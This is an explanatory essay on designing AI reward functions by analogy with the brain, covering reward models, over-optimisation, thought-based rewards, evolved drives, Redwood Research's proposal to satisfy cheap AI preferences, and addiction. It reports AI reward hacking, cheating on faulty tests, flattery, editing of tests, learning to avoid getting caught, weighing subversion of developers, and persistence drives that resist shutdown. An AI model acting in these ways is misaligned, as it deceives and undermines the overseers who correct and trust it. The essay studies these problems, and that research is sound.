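| Permission to cheat limited the spread in some models | Not expected: same behaviour, same reward | Partly: animals learn when an action pays, but not what permission means | No clear prediction |
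| July's agents tried hard to satisfy the scorer | Possible | Possible | Possible, where tests reward it |
| Misconduct returned when prompts resembled the old training | No clear prediction | Expected: fear returned in the rats' first box | Expected: the standard tests had missed it |
| AI researchers reduced ten known faults | Not expected: selection can't look for a remedy | Possible: further learning changes behaviour | Expected, for faults that someone can test |

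## What can the design of AI rewards take from the brain?

July's agents went to great lengths to satisfy a scorer, and the models that learned to cheat did so because faulty tests rewarded it. Animals, including people, also learn from imperfect rewards, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to fool their own reward circuits. Several researchers think developers could borrow from how those circuits work.

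### How developers train a reward model

A judge reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, $r_A$ or $r_B$, and the logistic function turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The reward model gives each option a 50% probability of being chosen when their scores are equal. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. Each judgement moves the two scores by an amount proportional to 1 minus that probability. The scores therefore move far more after a choice the model had put at 5% than after one it had put at 95%, similar to how a dopamine neuron responds most to surprises.

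Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, so the scale has no fixed zero and no level that counts as enough.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the reader, and 60% of judges pick that one. A reward model that correctly describes these judges will score the flattering answer about 0.4 higher. But a language model trained to get the highest possible score will flatter every time, rather than 60% of the time, because flattery always adds 0.4.

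The damage is greater when the reward model is simply wrong. Imagine that ordinary answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1 and that the reward model scores them perfectly, but that one answer in a thousand is worthless and gets an enormous score by mistake. If a developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its average quality is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times 0.999^{\,n}$$

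The fraction is the average quality of the best of $n$ ordinary answers, and the other factor is the chance that none of the $n$ answers is a mistake.

| Answers generated | 1 | 10 | 31 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the one kept | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The average score rises throughout the table, while quality peaks at 31 answers and then collapses. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of over-optimisation in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Making the small models bigger and training them on more of the large model's choices reduced the damage.

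Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer. If the original model flatters half the time, a penalty with $\beta=1$ holds flattery at 60%, the same rate at which the judges prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, flattery reaches 98%. The penalty therefore limits both how far the model can exploit a mistake and how far it can improve.

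### Reward models beside innate rewards

| | Innate rewards | A reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Detectors and rules that genes build, mostly for life | Usually every parameter during a training run, though developers can retrain it |
| What is learned | Forecasts that link innate signals to ideas such as "friend" | The whole scoring rule, from recorded judgements |
| What the learner can influence | What it eats, looks at and thinks about, and sometimes the circuits themselves | Normally only the answers it submits |
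| Effect of satiation | Food loses its reward as the animal fills up | None: the thousandth good answer scores as well as the first |

The sodium example from Keramati and Gutkin's theory shows how satiation works. If a rat's sodium level is 5, its best level is 10 and each mouthful of brine adds 2, the first mouthful gives a reward of 16, the second 8, the third 0 and the fourth −8. The rat stops drinking without anyone having to foresee what would happen if it drank a litre. By contrast, a reward model has to give the right score to every extreme answer, including kinds that no judge has seen.

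People can also interfere with their rewards. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. We approve because we put the patient's considered wishes above the reward. A developer who has carefully chosen a reward might not want an AI system to edit it. Current training has an advantage over the brain here, because language models rarely have access to their reward model. But an agent with access to the computer that runs its tests may be able to change the tests.

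### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In the magazine Asterisk, the researcher Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which signals to train on. He thinks neuroscience's most useful lesson is about these signals, and writes that evolution built a teacher inside the same brain as the learner.

Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. In Byrnes's theory, the brain's steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, so it can't recognize this situation on its own. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to forecast reactions such as tears or goosebumps. He uses the same kind of learned forecast to explain the salt experiment. Inputs that improve a forecast keep their connections, and the rest weaken. Marblestone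 suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

Songbirds provide some of the best evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from the memory, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can calculate rewards from something it has learned and change the calculation to suit the situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each connected to a different part of the fly's centre for learned associations. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That's weaker support, because those regions also control breathing, sleep and temperature, which may need their own specialised cells.

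None of this evidence comes from tests on an AI system. Marblestone concedes that if large language models can reach general intelligence without learning continuously, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

Byrnes wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He calls nearly all current ones "behaviourist" because they depend only on what someone could observe from outside, so he expects an AI trained on them to learn not to get caught rather than to be honest. He contrasts this with how people would respond to an imaginary offer from an all-powerful being. If you press a button, a planet of billions of happy aliens will vanish, your spouse will get a bubble tea, and nobody will ever know. Almost anyone would refuse, even though they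 wouldn't be punished for accepting.

Byrnes's explanation is that human rewards respond to thoughts. For example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in plain view but not for one that you know is behind the sofa. If the punishing feeling of fear came only from this detector, you would learn to feel better by closing your eyes. A predictor that has learned what accompanies spiders can continue the punishment while the spider is out of sight. In the same way, imagining the dead aliens, or a friend's face on hearing about them, is unpleasant in itself.

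In an AI system, the equivalent would be a reward based partly on readings of the network's internal activity. Some agents already have a simple version, a curiosity reward that depends on how badly the agent predicted what it saw next. But readings of internal activity are another proxy, and training strengthens whatever scores well, including ways of thinking that the detector misreads.

People do something similar with their own sympathy. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes how someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can get relief by helping. They can also get it by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine or doesn't matter, or coming to see the friend as an enemy or as less than a person. He thinks a second drive partly prevents these other responses, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion.

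### Mammalian emotions and artificial drives

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests that an AI system learning what people value by watching them should start from seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp described in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A good first guess about human values would let the system learn from fewer examples and make fewer terrible mistakes. Without one, a household robot might treat the family dog as food before it learned that the family loves the dog.

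Sarma and Hay also hope that simpler values lie beneath many disagreements. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian because of the noodles, they can both be happy with Thai.

They tested none of this, though they suggest comparing the goals a system infers from videos of people with those it infers from videos of other mammals. They also blur the difference between understanding mammalian emotions and having them, as when they imagine an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure". It's useful for a household robot to understand rage, but nobody wants it to feel rage. Language models now learn about human wishes in far more detail from pretraining than seven emotions could provide, so knowing what people want is no longer the main difficulty.

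In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes giving an AI agent a separate component that decides whether to continue, stop or change what it's doing, while a language model works out how to do it. People currently write most of those decisions into the software around the model, as schedules, retries and stopping rules. Shkolnikov wants them to come from an adaptive drive, as they do in a bacterium that swims towards food.

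The experiment tests only whether a drive can arise without a reasoning system or a reward for particular behaviour. A controller moves a simulated body around a dish. In the tasks that require sensing, the controller has just 20 adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel, three times for each condition.

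- In the first world, a rough guidance system already brought the body close to the food. Selection found an exploit, a constant backward push that froze the body's heading and left it just inside the feeding zone. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better.
- In the second, the guidance was out of date, so a constant push could keep the body near food at most 40.5% of the time. The evolved controllers learned to use their sensors and managed 68%, 74% and 86%, against 67% for the hand-built one.
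- In the third, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor. Controllers that could no longer evolve spent less than 1% of their time near food, while evolving populations recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs.

This is natural selection on a very small scale, and it kept whatever lasted. Shkolnikov points out that the same process could eliminate behaviour that respects a safety rule if breaking the rule helped a system persist. Nobody has yet built the full combination of drive and language model. Even if the combination worked, a drive selected for persistence seems ill-suited to a system that people need to be able to switch off.

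### Satisfying an AI system's cheap preferences

Most people would steal food if they were starving, so a sensible society tries to make sure they can eat without stealing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that if training has left a model with an unintended wish that is easy to grant, such as a wish for high scores, developers should consider granting it as long as they don't catch the model undermining them.

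A hungry dog may work harder for a trainer who is watching, but when it is out of sight or near a spilled bag of food, it is less useful than one that has eaten. Redwood Research is mainly thinking of work that people can't easily check, such as AI safety research. On that kind of work, a model preoccupied with its score might produce something that only looks good, while a satisfied model might be freer to help.

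The developers first look for a payment that the model values as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They then give the model that payment on every task unless they catch it misbehaving. Let $p$ be its estimate of the chance that subversion would succeed, and $c$ its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If it has no other unintended wishes, subversion is the better choice only when

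$$p>0.99\,c$$

A model that fully trusts its developers would need to be 99% sure of success. If it thinks there's a 30% chance that they will pay, a 30% chance of success is enough. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the developers' honesty.

The only trial so far was informal and consisted of two conversations. The author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It chose the donation in one conversation and refused to choose in the other. Both times it said it had no hidden preferences of this kind. Two conversations are too few to show whether this was true or whether it denied having them because it expected disapproval.

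Redwood Research lists several ways the scheme could fail. A satisfied model might give up after its program fails the tests for the tenth time. Retraining it to work harder might make the old reward seem too small. The most serious risk is that the model also has a more ambitious goal. If nine-tenths of its unintended motivation is a desire for scores and the rest is a desire for power, satisfying the desire for scores removes the motivation that competed with the desire for power.

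Hunger is also an imperfect comparison, because a meal changes something that the brain measures and a high score has no similar effect in a language model. Pass-or-fail tests at least have a maximum score, but reward-model scores don't, so a model that learned to pursue them might always pursue higher ones.

### Safety in several drives

Having many rewards may protect animals from pursuing any one of them to excess. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) respond to the theory of John and colleagues by pointing to the hypothalamus, which has separate circuits for eating, drinking and mating. Each of these goals is a rough proxy for fitness, but balancing them serves fitness better than pursuing any one to excess. An animal that finds an endless supply of sugar will still stop eating to drink, sleep or run from a fox.

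This protection depends on satiation as well as on the number of rewards. Suppose an AI system has one score for helpfulness and another for honesty. Plan A earns 10 on each, and plan B earns 40 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty. If the developer adds the scores, B wins by 40 to 20. If each score instead works like a drive with a target of 10, and the penalty is the square of any shortfall, A has no penalty and B has a penalty of 100, so A wins. Helpfulness beyond the target can't make up for dishonesty. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used works on the same principle.

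Several signals also help only if they fail in different places. Average the scores of $k$ reward models whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate with one another at $\rho$, and the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging ten reward models with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a tenth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of a single model's, and even a thousand models would leave it above 0.5. Reward models trained on the same judgements all learn the judges' bias towards flattery. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models made some of the same mistakes.

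The brain's drives measure different things with different sensors, which probably explains their robustness better than their number does. A developer could imitate this by combining human judgement, automatic tests and readings from inside the network. A little evidence comes from simpler agents. Shkolnikov cites work in which agents with a separate learner for each bodily need coped well with changing environments. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that different kinds of internal reward could correct each other's faults. For example, an agent rewarded for having many possible effects on its surroundings may stay in one small area where it has plenty of options, and a reward for novelty might draw it out. Belikov proposes experiments but hasn't run them.

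Metoyer's reset button is a warning against relying on this, because different sensors don't help if one action can satisfy them all.

### What a copy of the brain would bring with it

Addiction is a counterexample to the idea that a balance of goals keeps a system from getting stuck on one. People have dozens of drives, but a drug can still override most of them, which Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe as the system getting stuck on a single goal. In 2004 David Redish proposed that cocaine adds a burst of dopamine that no prediction can cancel. If the resulting error is always at least 0.2, a learner that corrects by half of each error raises the drug's value by at least 0.1 every time, without limit. This can't be the full explanation, because Leigh Panlilio and colleagues reported in 2007 that cocaine still produces blocking in rats, meaning that they learn less about a new cue when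 another cue already predicts the drug. A permanent error should rule that out. Still, a signal that one input can raise directly and without limit is a fault that developers should look for in their own rewards.

Some human rewards work perfectly well and are cruel. Byrnes's hypothesis is that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you:

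| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good | Approval: their admiration feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: picking a fight feels good |

If Byrnes is right, compassion and spite differ by one setting in the same circuit. A developer could try to leave out the setting that produces spite, but sympathy can also be dangerous. An agent that cared only about how happy people felt would have a reason to secretly put antidepressants in their drinks. He thinks people mostly refrain from such things because they want approval.

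The circuits also operate in a child who depends on other people for years. USC Dornsife describes a study in which people came to care more about someone whose joy had repeatedly coincided with their own rewards, and the feeling lasted after the rewards stopped. If ordinary affection grows partly in this way, it depends on experience as well as innate reward. Fiske (2009), in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, argues that people have to recognise another mind before they can empathise with it, and that they quickly sort others by how warm and competent they seem. An AI system that never needed anyone's help might sort people very differently.

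Nobody knows how the innate half works either. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes offers what he calls a sketch, and its central neuron groups are hypothetical. Researchers also disagree about whether empathy has a dedicated circuit. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, because another person's pain resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, an AI that learns in the right way might develop some empathy without anyone designing it, but if Byrnes is right, developers will have to build it in.

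Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts. Biologists have done this for decades with voles, because prairie voles form lasting pairs and some of their close relatives don't. The standard explanation centered on the receptor for the hormone oxytocin. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without a working receptor, and the animals still formed pairs and raised their young.
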